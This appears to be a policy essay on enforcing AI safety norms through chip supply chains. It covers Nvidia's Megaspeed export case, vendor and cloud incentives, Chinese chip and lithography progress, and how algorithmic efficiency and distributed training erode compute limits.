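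Huang explained that decision in Senate testimony on 3 December 2026. Data centres often leave new computers in their boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed. He said Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", The Korea Times reported. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales.

A sample of GPU boxes is good evidence only if the inspector chooses which ones to open. Suppose a customer has 1,000 boxes and 100 of them are empty. An inspector who opens 50 at random will almost certainly find an empty one, but a customer who chooses the boxes can show only full ones.

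On 20 November 2025, five months after the no-sell decision, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes this alongside his later testimony. The statement could have been literally true, since Nvidia might have suspected Megaspeed without finding proof, but it omitted that a customer had limited the inspections. Huang also told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed had deployed, which would not necessarily include chips still in boxes. Dan Traficonte, an expert on US-China technology competition, told CBS News that Megaspeed might have evaded Nvidia even if Nvidia did everything it could.

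The US government took public action 17 months after Nvidia did. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers that need a licence for US exports, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS denies such licences by default. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the listing would have little effect because it lacked a special provision for foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

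McGuire also says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's decision, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. If it didn't, Megaspeed could have evaded it by ordering under a subsidiary's name.

The table separates the main claims from what anyone had established by early December 2026.

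| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| People have smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China | Huang said he believed this |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | The Justice Department is investigating but has not charged it; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing; Nvidia says it has found no proof |
| Megaspeed kept buying after June 2025 | McGuire alleges this; the departments' joint statement does not address it |
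| Nvidia broke export law | Huang denies it; the Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas |
| Apex, an Alibaba unit on the blacklist, could help divert chips | The Commerce Department gave this risk as its reason; Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies diversion |

Despite the subpoenas, investigators do not view Nvidia as a target, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

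The hearings also raised doubts about who was in charge of compliance at Nvidia. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for it, but Teter told them he was not. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company. Huang also had a relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive from late 2024 to early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. That period includes the no-sell decision and his statement of November 2025. He told neither the board nor the government, so neither could manage the conflict of interest. He says he does not believe he gave her any confidential information.

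Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee export controls, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Nvidia now requires some customers to run Fleet Intelligence.

Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling", because it was too complex, and that companies and governments had to work together. He had an interest in sharing the blame, but the Megaspeed case supports him. Nvidia could stop selling on suspicion, which was faster than waiting for a government listing, but it could not force Megaspeed to open its boxes or make other companies reveal where they had sent servers. Enforcing a safety norm would be harder still for a vendor, because physically inspecting hardware doesn't show whether a developer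 has tested its model properly.

### Nvidia's incentives

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). At that margin, if Nvidia refused a $1 billion order and nobody else bought the chips, it would lose about $750 million in gross profit.

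Chips were so scarce in late 2026 that a vendor could probably refuse one buyer and sell to another. Nvidia's interim chief executive said demand was so strong that customers renewing rentals of older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. If supply catches up with demand, each refusal will cost a vendor more in lost sales, so its willingness to enforce rules may weaken just as chips become easier to get.

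The cost also depends on the customer. The largest cloud companies, which Nvidia calls hyperscalers, brought in $60.1 billion of the quarter's revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If five companies shared that equally, each would have spent about $12 billion in three months. Nvidia could afford to lose Megaspeed, but losing one of these customers would cost it much more. These companies also develop or host many of the most capable models.

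Nvidia also finances some of its customers, as Observer notes. As a lender, it could attach safety conditions to its financing as well as its sales. But it would have a reason to overlook violations, because a cloud company that cannot get chips may be unable to repay its debts.

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists increased from four to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. In July–September 2026 it spent $2.2 million, a company record but only slightly more than Anthropic's $2.1 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Nvidia spends only about $1 on lobbying for every $50,000 of revenue.

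Nvidia's lobbying goals are more informative than its lobbying budget. In December 2025, Congress planned to leave limits on Nvidia's and AMD's foreign sales out of the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg called a win for Nvidia's lobbying, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD reportedly asked the Trump administration to help remove provisions based on the AI Overwatch Act from the next defence bill and sought changes to the Chip Security Act. They argued that overly broad restrictions could encourage China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

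This argument could be correct even though Nvidia benefits from it, but Nvidia's position has been hard to separate from its interest in sales. In April 2026, an interviewer repeatedly asked Huang whether giving China stronger chips could pose a threat. *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Huang at one point replied that he wanted the interviewer to acknowledge that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial".

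China now contributes little to Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the October quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue, and its next forecast assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China. Huang has said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero under the export controls, so the lobbying is mostly about regaining that market. A safety rule that applied to every buyer but barely reduced sales might meet less resistance.

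On 29 September 2026, the day Politico reported on the lobbying against the chip bills, Nvidia signed a voluntary White House safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers the signatories' own internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It has no legal force, and its reported terms do not require Nvidia to refuse chips to a developer that breaks its promises.

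Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which would give it another way to enforce norms. As the site's owner, it could remove a dangerous model or close an account. But Nvidia would also have more reason to encourage people to download and run models, which requires chips. The purchase would create a conflict of interest too. If an attack like the July 2026 break-in happened afterward, Nvidia would own the victim, might also supply the attacker, and would have to decide whether to punish one of its largest customers.

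### Restrictions that protected sales

Nvidia has restricted how people use its chips before, for commercial reasons. In late 2017 it added a clause to the software licence for its GeForce gaming cards that forbade their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Gaming cards were much cheaper than Nvidia's data-centre chips, and some customers found them good enough for AI. Nvidia said it had not designed the cards for continuous use in data centres, which was a legitimate concern, but the clause also pushed customers towards the more expensive data-centre chips.

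Nvidia said it did not intend to stop non-commercial research, and it kept the clause in later versions of the licence. Small cloud companies still rented out gaming cards openly. A contract term works best against large companies, which have lawyers to read it and a relationship with the vendor to protect.

In February 2021, Nvidia built a limiter into its new RTX 3060 that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, because cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers could not find them. At the same time, it introduced a separate line of products for miners. A month later, Nvidia accidentally published software that lifted the restriction. Miners gradually recovered more of the lost speed on other cards, and by May 2022 they had defeated the limiter completely. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia then removed the limiter.

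Nvidia had a strong commercial motive in both cases, so a lack of will doesn't explain the limited success. The mining limiter was also easier to design than a safety limiter would be, because Ethereum mining is one particular calculation, which is much easier to recognise than a dangerous model.

Gamers and miners bought millions of gaming cards, often anonymously. Large AI developers concentrate their accelerators in data centres and want repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips, so Nvidia would have more to withhold from a developer that removed a safety limiter than it had from a miner.

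### Alternatives and penalties

A vendor acting alone doesn't meet Kraakman's third condition, because Google and Anthropic can do without it. Kantrowitz notes that OpenAI is the only one of the top three AI laboratories that relies on Nvidia's GPUs. If Nvidia imposed safety terms that other vendors did not, it would have the most influence over OpenAI and over smaller developers that cannot easily change their software. The terms would put those developers at a disadvantage without making the whole industry safer.

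A law that applied to every vendor would solve most of this problem, because AMD, Google and Amazon would have to refuse the same customers as Nvidia. The law would work less well when the vendor was also the developer, since Google would have to refuse TPUs to its own Gemini team.

The law would also have to make refusal worthwhile. In the United States, the civil penalty for an export violation can be as much as twice the value of the transaction. If a vendor makes a gross profit of 75 cents on each dollar of sales, a forbidden sale of value V is unprofitable on average only if the chance p of paying the full penalty satisfies

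p × 2V > 0.75V, so p > 37.5 per cent.

A chance that high would require very good enforcement. But when chips are scarce, the vendor could sell the same chips to a lawful buyer, so it gains only the extra that the forbidden buyer pays. If that premium is 10 per cent, a 5 per cent chance of the full penalty is enough to cancel it. The calculation leaves out reputation and the possibility of prison for deliberate violations, both of which strengthen deterrence. It suggests that governments can get vendors to cooperate with limited enforcement during a shortage but may need much better detection once chips are plentiful.

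A vendor must also believe that the government would impose the penalty. The United States can bar a company from exporting, but barring Nvidia would hurt its customers, its investors and the government's own AI plans. Huang's brief departure gives reason to doubt that the government would do it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he resigned as the board prepared to remove him and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. Days before his return, the board's chair had told investors that the board had ruled out reinstating him. Trump has acknowledged that he supported Huang partly out of concern about the falling stock market. A president who is reluctant to see Nvidia lose its chief executive might be even more reluctant to stop its exports.

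The legal definition of knowledge also affects whether vendors investigate their customers. Huang told the Senate he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. A law that punished vendors only for sales to customers they believed were diverting chips would give them an incentive not to investigate. The presumption of knowledge in the November 2026 rule on remote access reduces this incentive.

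Heavier liability could make vendors too cautious instead. If a vendor faced billions of dollars in penalties for a customer's conduct, it would have reason to turn away small cloud companies and foreign universities that were expensive to check. The vendor would lose little revenue, but those customers might have no other practical source of chips.

### Accountability

Even an effective private enforcer needs some limit on its power. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) examines laws that make companies police other companies, often by writing inspection rights into their contracts and punishing the violations they find. Van Loo sees this as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that poor design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

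Nvidia's commercial interests could decide which norms it enforced. In 2017, for example, it exempted blockchain processing from its ban on using gaming cards in data centres, but in 2021 it slowed Ethereum mining on new gaming cards. This change in its treatment of cryptocurrency followed its product strategy. If Nvidia could choose among safety norms, it would have reason to prefer those that cost it little or burdened its less profitable customers.

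A customer also needs a way to challenge a refusal. When the Commerce Department puts a company on the Entity List, it publishes the decision, and the company can apply in writing to be removed. The courts have little power to review these decisions, but Alibaba could at least see the listing and dispute it publicly. A vendor can cut off a customer without any official notice, as The Legal 500 warns. The customer might also struggle to find out why. Two days before Huang described the Megaspeed decision to the Senate, he told House committees that he did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

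Regulators could require vendors to give written reasons for suspending sales to a customer and to allow an appeal to an independent body. A customer that was diverting chips could use a long appeal to divert more, so the vendor would need to suspend sales before the appeal, and the appeal would need to be quick.

Enforcement duties could strengthen Nvidia's dominance. Part of the cost of inspecting data centres worldwide does not depend on how many chips a vendor sells. A $100 million programme would take about 0.02 per cent of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that sold $500 million worth of chips a year. Inspections might also give Nvidia information about competitors. Google, for instance, runs both Nvidia's Rubin chips and its own TPUs for cloud customers, and would not want Nvidia's staff to learn how many TPUs it had. A shared inspectorate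 that any vendor could use would reduce both problems.

The opposing view is that vendors only carry out rules made by elected governments. Huang told the Senate that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". On this view, a vendor that refuses a forbidden sale is like a pharmacist who asks for a prescription. Voters can replace the government that made the rule, so the vendor doesn't need democratic authority of its own.

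This argument is convincing when a rule leaves little to interpret, such as a ban on sales to companies headquartered in China, but less so when the vendor has to exercise judgement. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted the company, and the departments' joint statement gives no reason for Nvidia's decision. Most safety norms would require even more judgement, because someone has to decide whether a developer's tests are adequate. Moreover, foreign customers cannot vote in US elections.

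The argument also depends on the government being independent of the vendor. According to RedState, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case. Senators also questioned Huang about a $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom. Huang said he did not believe Trump had expected anything in return for helping him get his job back, and nobody has established that Nvidia obtained favourable treatment improperly. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight".

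### Cloud companies and foundries

A cloud company's power to stop its service at once matters most in the middle of a training run. If a developer breaks a rule on day 60 of a 146-day run, its cloud company can prevent the remaining 59 per cent of the run. A hardware vendor that refused the developer's next order would not affect that run.

This is also an argument for renting chips to foreign developers rather than refusing to serve them. ChinaTalk's *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?* discusses rental to Chinese companies as a way for cloud providers to earn money while keeping a "kill switch", though a customer who is cut off can keep any weights it has already copied.

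According to ChinaTalk, the Remote Access Security Act would cover only single-customer clusters large enough for frontier training, and exclude smaller allocations and rentals for inference. Cloud companies could therefore concentrate their checks on relatively few customers, though they could miss projects split across smaller allocations.

Megaspeed shows the main weakness of relying on cloud companies. As a cloud company, it was supposed to check its customers, while Nvidia was supposed to check it. Although an honest cloud company can see much more than a vendor, a dishonest one can hide both its customers and its chips. A regulator would therefore need vendors or inspectors to check the cloud companies, and the cloud companies to check the developers.

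Cloud companies lose rent when they cut off a customer, which gives them a reason to be lenient. But some of them also compete with their customers, which gives them a reason to be harsh. If Google cut Anthropic off on safety grounds, for example, it would also weaken a rival. A customer's right to an independent appeal is therefore even more important when its vendor is also a competitor.

Foundries know too little about developers to police them, but they are well placed to enforce rules about who may have chips made. In October 2024, TSMC stopped shipments to the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one in an AI processor from Huawei, which is under US sanctions. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC could stop production as soon as it learned of the match, but by then it had already made the chips.

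| | Chip vendor | Cloud company | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | Orders, deliveries and the results of inspections | Customers, hours of use and network traffic | Chip designs and numbers of wafers |
| What it can withhold | New chips, updates and repairs | Computing power, immediately | Production of an entire design |
| Where a refused customer can go | Other vendors, resellers or cloud companies | Other cloud companies | Almost nowhere for the most advanced chips |
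| Main commercial conflict | Lost sales and unpaid loans | Lost rent, or a chance to weaken a rival | Loss of one of a few large customers |
| Rule it is best placed to enforce | Limits on who may buy chips | Limits on the size of rented training runs | Limits on who may have chips made |

Cloud companies are the most useful gatekeepers for developers that rent computing power from them, provided that someone also checks the cloud companies. Google trains Gemini on its own chips and has no such gatekeeper, so the US government would have to regulate it directly.

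## How long the chokepoints can last

Governments and vendors can enforce rules through chips only while developers depend on a supply that someone can cut off. China could build a rival supply. Better algorithms could let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Developers could spread training over many small sites or keep using the chips they already own. These changes are happening at very different speeds, and several weaken some rules while leaving others intact.

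### Chinese processors and memory

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The latest, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output for the year would be about 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million.

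The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result from assumptions that favoured Huawei. It assumed Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and found that the total computing power of Huawei's output would still fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, has a forecast that looks more favourable to China, with Chinese companies shipping 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13 per cent of the world market. But this figure includes Huawei's Chinese competitors and appears to count chips regardless of speed.

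Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls on it took effect, and Huawei will use up its share in 2026. About 750,000 of its chips this year have slower memory instead, which suits only part of the work of running a model. Another 430,000 use the stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

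Even 240,000 may be too many. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of this memory but has not said who makes it.

Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to move. It attributes Nvidia's advantage over what Huawei could produce with only Chinese memory to two factors: how much usable memory each company has, and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte.

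| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | about 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028, Huawei's main problem will be the processors. There is probably enough factory capacity to make them. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (2025) relays a projection that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026; 20,000 a month might be enough for several million chips a year. But SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking one layer of processor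 on another, but its first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip.

Huawei sometimes beats its schedule. In September it said its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). It also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, with up to 8,192 in a design due at the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's strongest area but notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well such large systems work.

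Huawei's small share of world output matters a great deal in a commercial race but less to a regulator that wants to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed size. The 320,000 Huawei chips with modern high-bandwidth memory have about as much arithmetic power as 160,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 5×10²⁶ operations in about three months. By 2030, on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s a year, at least half of what Nvidia makes today.

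For now, software limits China's ability to train AI models on its own chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, but it and other leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones mostly to run finished models. China can therefore already avoid much of the control over how people use AI, and it may be only a few years from avoiding control over training at today's scale.

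### Chinese lithography

SMIC prints its most advanced chips with ASML's immersion machines, which use the older 193-nanometre light and a layer of water that sharpens the image. In July 2026 a Chinese state-owned company, Aishengna, was reported to have begun mass-producing its own version. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters story based partly on an anonymous source, gives a target of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines planned for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year, but finds that Chinese companies have advanced much further in equipment for adding and removing material on a wafer.

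*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) points out that only a month before this news, the AI Futures Project had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The forecast could still prove right, because five machines that need testing do not amount to commercial-scale production. Analysts at the bank UBS expect volume production in two to five years, according to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026), a Vietnamese account. It adds that a chipmaker usually needs at least two years to evaluate and approve a completely new lithography machine for production. Machines delivered at the end of 2026 might therefore contribute little before the end of 2028.

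An industry expert cited in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* said that one of the Chinese companies whose staff joined Aishengna had spent about ten years promising an advanced machine "in half a year" without delivering one.

If the new machines work, SMIC will be able to use them to replace equipment it already has, but not to print finer circuits. The United States and the Netherlands would then do less damage by stopping sales and repairs of ASML's older machines, which is the kind of restriction the Match Act would tighten.

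Finer circuits require EUV, where ASML's monopoly looks much safer. China built a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 that produced EUV light but had made no chips by the end of that year. In October 2026 another company, Landau Flint, exhibited a prototype light source. Its staff estimated that volume production was three to five years away, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), a Russian report. One of the company's systems produces just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. UBS does not expect China to have production EUV machines within a decade.

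### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market has fallen to zero. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 per cent (678,000 of about 2 million chips) and Huawei's at 28 per cent (572,000) for the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

The two figures probably measure different things. Huang may have meant new, licensed sales of Nvidia's main data-centre chips, since he told shareholders in June that the company had earned nothing from its H200 licences. IDC counts shipments of AI accelerators and did not say which Nvidia models it included. The chips it counted could be older stock, weaker cards that need no licence, or smuggled chips. Smuggling alone is unlikely to explain the total, because 678,000 chips in six months would be nearly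 ten times the rate CNAS estimated for 2024.

Huang's figure is also convenient for Nvidia, which wants looser controls. It was not literally true for the whole year, since Nvidia still shipped some Hopper products to China in the October quarter.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is nonetheless falling rapidly, according to IDC's data. Nvidia supplied 55 per cent of the about 4 million accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. These shares count chips regardless of their power, so Nvidia may still supply a larger share of the computing power. But a threat to withhold Nvidia's chips affects fewer Chinese buyers each year.

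### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms reduce the amount of computing power needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7×10²⁴ operations

in three years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how much difference the rate makes, with H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

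| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,500 |
| 3-fold | 3.7×10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 33 |
| 60-fold | 4.6×10²⁰ | less than 1 |

At the highest rate, one H100 could do in two weeks what once took a large data centre three months. That rate seems unlikely to last for three years. But even at the lowest rate, the model would go from one that only a large company can afford to one that many universities can.

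The same arithmetic gives a lifetime for any limit on computing power. If a capability needs C operations now and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will come within reach of someone with c operations after

t = ln(C ÷ c) ÷ ln(r) years.

A customer just under the limit in the November 2026 rule can perform about 9.5×10²⁴ operations a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would come within that customer's annual capacity in 2.1 years if the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year, or in seven months if they fall by a factor of 60. Regulators could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor more customers, including smaller ones. Barnett thinks control through computing power would become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

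Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips. A small developer can now match last year's best models, but a large one can use the same improvement to train an even more capable model. The developers with the most chips will therefore usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others will reach them later.

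Huawei's output is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. If a developer had a twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power and got no more, it would need 2.9 years to match what the leader can do today, assuming its methods became three times as efficient each year. It would need 1.4 years if efficiency rose tenfold a year, and about nine months if it rose 60-fold. The delay is longer if leading developers keep their methods secret and shorter if followers can train on the output of the leader's models.

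Chip control can therefore delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. A delay is useful for some norms, such as requiring the largest developers to test their models, because governments learn about a new danger before most people can reproduce it and have time to prepare defences. If the norm is that nobody should ever have a certain kind of model, a delay of one to three years only postpones its failure.

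Barnett accepts this and concludes that any lasting limit on training would also need restrictions on research. He suggests tracking the relatively few people who can advance the field and interviewing them regularly. Chip controls would do little to enforce such a rule, which Barnett warns would work far less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Training over many sites

A developer could also avoid a limit on the size of data centres by training one model across many small ones. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of text. The models with 10 billion weights that developers have trained over ordinary internet connections would therefore need about 6×10²² operations for a trillion tokens. In 2026 Lidin and colleagues described a larger one, Covenant-72B, whose contributors could join and leave during training. It has 72 billion weights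 and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 7.2×10¹⁰ × 1.1×10¹² ≈ 4.8×10²³ operations.

That is about a thousandth of the compute in a frontier run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A single site with 1,000 H100s could have done the same work in two weeks. The demonstrations show that slow connections no longer rule out training of this kind, but the demonstrations still used far less compute than the models that most worry regulators.

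A well-funded developer could attempt a much larger training run by splitting it across rented clusters, each just below the November limit. If splitting the work caused no slowdown, the developer would need 53 clusters for a year to perform 5×10²⁶ operations. This would break the rule, which counts linked data centres as one, but officials would have to discover that the clusters were connected. After two years in which efficiency tripled annually, six clusters would be enough to train an equally capable model, and they would be much easier to hide.

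Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce the permitted size of clusters, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that shared training produces. He admits that a competent opponent might disguise the traffic, and that lower limits make monitoring more intrusive.

### Chips already in use

Chips already sold keep running when suppliers stop selling new ones. According to IDC, companies shipped about 6 million accelerators in China between January 2025 and June 2026, nearly half of them from Nvidia. If every foreign supplier stopped selling to China, most of these chips would probably keep working for years. Customers were still renewing rentals of H100-generation chips in late 2026.

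How much this matters depends on the norm. A company with 100,000 H100s and no prospect of more would soon fall behind the frontier, so it would have a strong reason to obey a regulator that controls new supply. But it could still exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations many times over with the chips it already had. The longer governments wait to impose such a limit, the more chips they will have to find. Barnett thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already in use, and warns that states might stockpile chips if they expected a ban.

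Most AI computing power now goes to running models, and this share may grow. City News Service reports that China's AI systems process about 500 trillion tokens a day. If they use an average of 20 billion weights per token, that takes about 2×10²⁵ operations a day. Five days of ordinary use would then take as much computation as a training run at the old US reporting threshold. As use grows, a secret training run becomes a smaller part of the total and harder to notice.

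This growth makes chip supply more important commercially, because a company that can't get more chips can't serve more customers. But Chinese chips are also most adequate for running models. A supplier can stop a company from selling a dangerous model to hundreds of millions of people, but it would struggle to stop a small group from running a stolen copy on a few GPUs.

### Substitution and retaliation

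Governments also lose their leverage sooner when they use it. Huang argues that US controls handed a $50 billion market to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and had large orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for 2026. Those orders pay for Huawei's next designs, and as more developers use its chips, Huawei learns which faults in its software to fix.

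But China was already planning to replace foreign chips before the United States restricted them. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* traces the policy to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. The US blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and restricted the wider Chinese chip industry in 2022. The Insider's expert also recalls lithography promises going back about ten years, so the controls cannot have started that effort.

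Export controls probably did speed up China's efforts to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Kwang and Lee say that China has been accelerating its investment toward that goal. State-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023, ten months after the first controls on AI chips, and researchers founded Landau Flint in 2024. This timing is only suggestive, because a government with a ten-year plan would have founded some companies in those years anyway. The stronger evidence is that Alibaba and ByteDance had little commercial reason to choose Huawei's chips while they could freely buy better ones from Nvidia.

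The effect also depends on what a government withholds. Blocking chip sales gives Huawei customers, but blocking sales of EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The United States has done both, and Huawei now has more demand than it can meet. Huawei raised the price of its best chip, the Ascend 950DT, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September 2026, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026), which attributes price rises across the Chinese industry to the memory shortage.

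At that price, Nvidia's B300 offers more than six times as much peak arithmetic per dollar, if it costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes. At the grey-market price of $1 million for a server with eight B300s, it still offers about twice as much. A company that could lawfully buy from Nvidia would therefore have a commercial reason to accept a fairly expensive safety audit rather than switch to Huawei. It might still switch if it expected to lose access to Nvidia's chips whatever it did, or if its government told it to.

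Baptista and Pan report that the Chinese government requires companies to get approval before they import even the Nvidia chips that US law allows to be sold to China.

China can also retaliate. In December 2024, a day after the US announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of antimony, gallium and germanium to the US. The last two are used in some chips. In October 2025, after the US extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Retaliation can weaken US leverage long before China's chip industry catches up, because it makes the US less willing to carry out its threats.

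Other countries are less able to retaliate or build substitutes, so leverage over their developers should last longer. But they too have noticed how often American policy changes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says US-aligned states must be careful about relying for their security on AI systems they do not control, and links the growth of national AI projects to this concern.

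### Concentration or layers

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to deliberately keep the chip supply chain concentrated to preserve the option of restraining AI later, even if nobody wants to use it now. He recommends export controls to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept future inspections. He would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

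He argues mainly that many of the losses are hard to undo. A government can restore a lapsed inspection programme, but it cannot make researchers forget a more efficient training method, and it would struggle to collect chips that had spread across the world. Nobody knows in advance how much spread is too much, so he favours acting early.

Chatham House argues that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, because smuggling has outpaced enforcement and developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did. It adds that countries gain as much from using AI widely as from building the best model. It proposes layering training thresholds, restrictions on who can run which queries on a model, and identity checks for customers who reach frontier systems through the cloud, so that an opponent would have to get around all of them at once.

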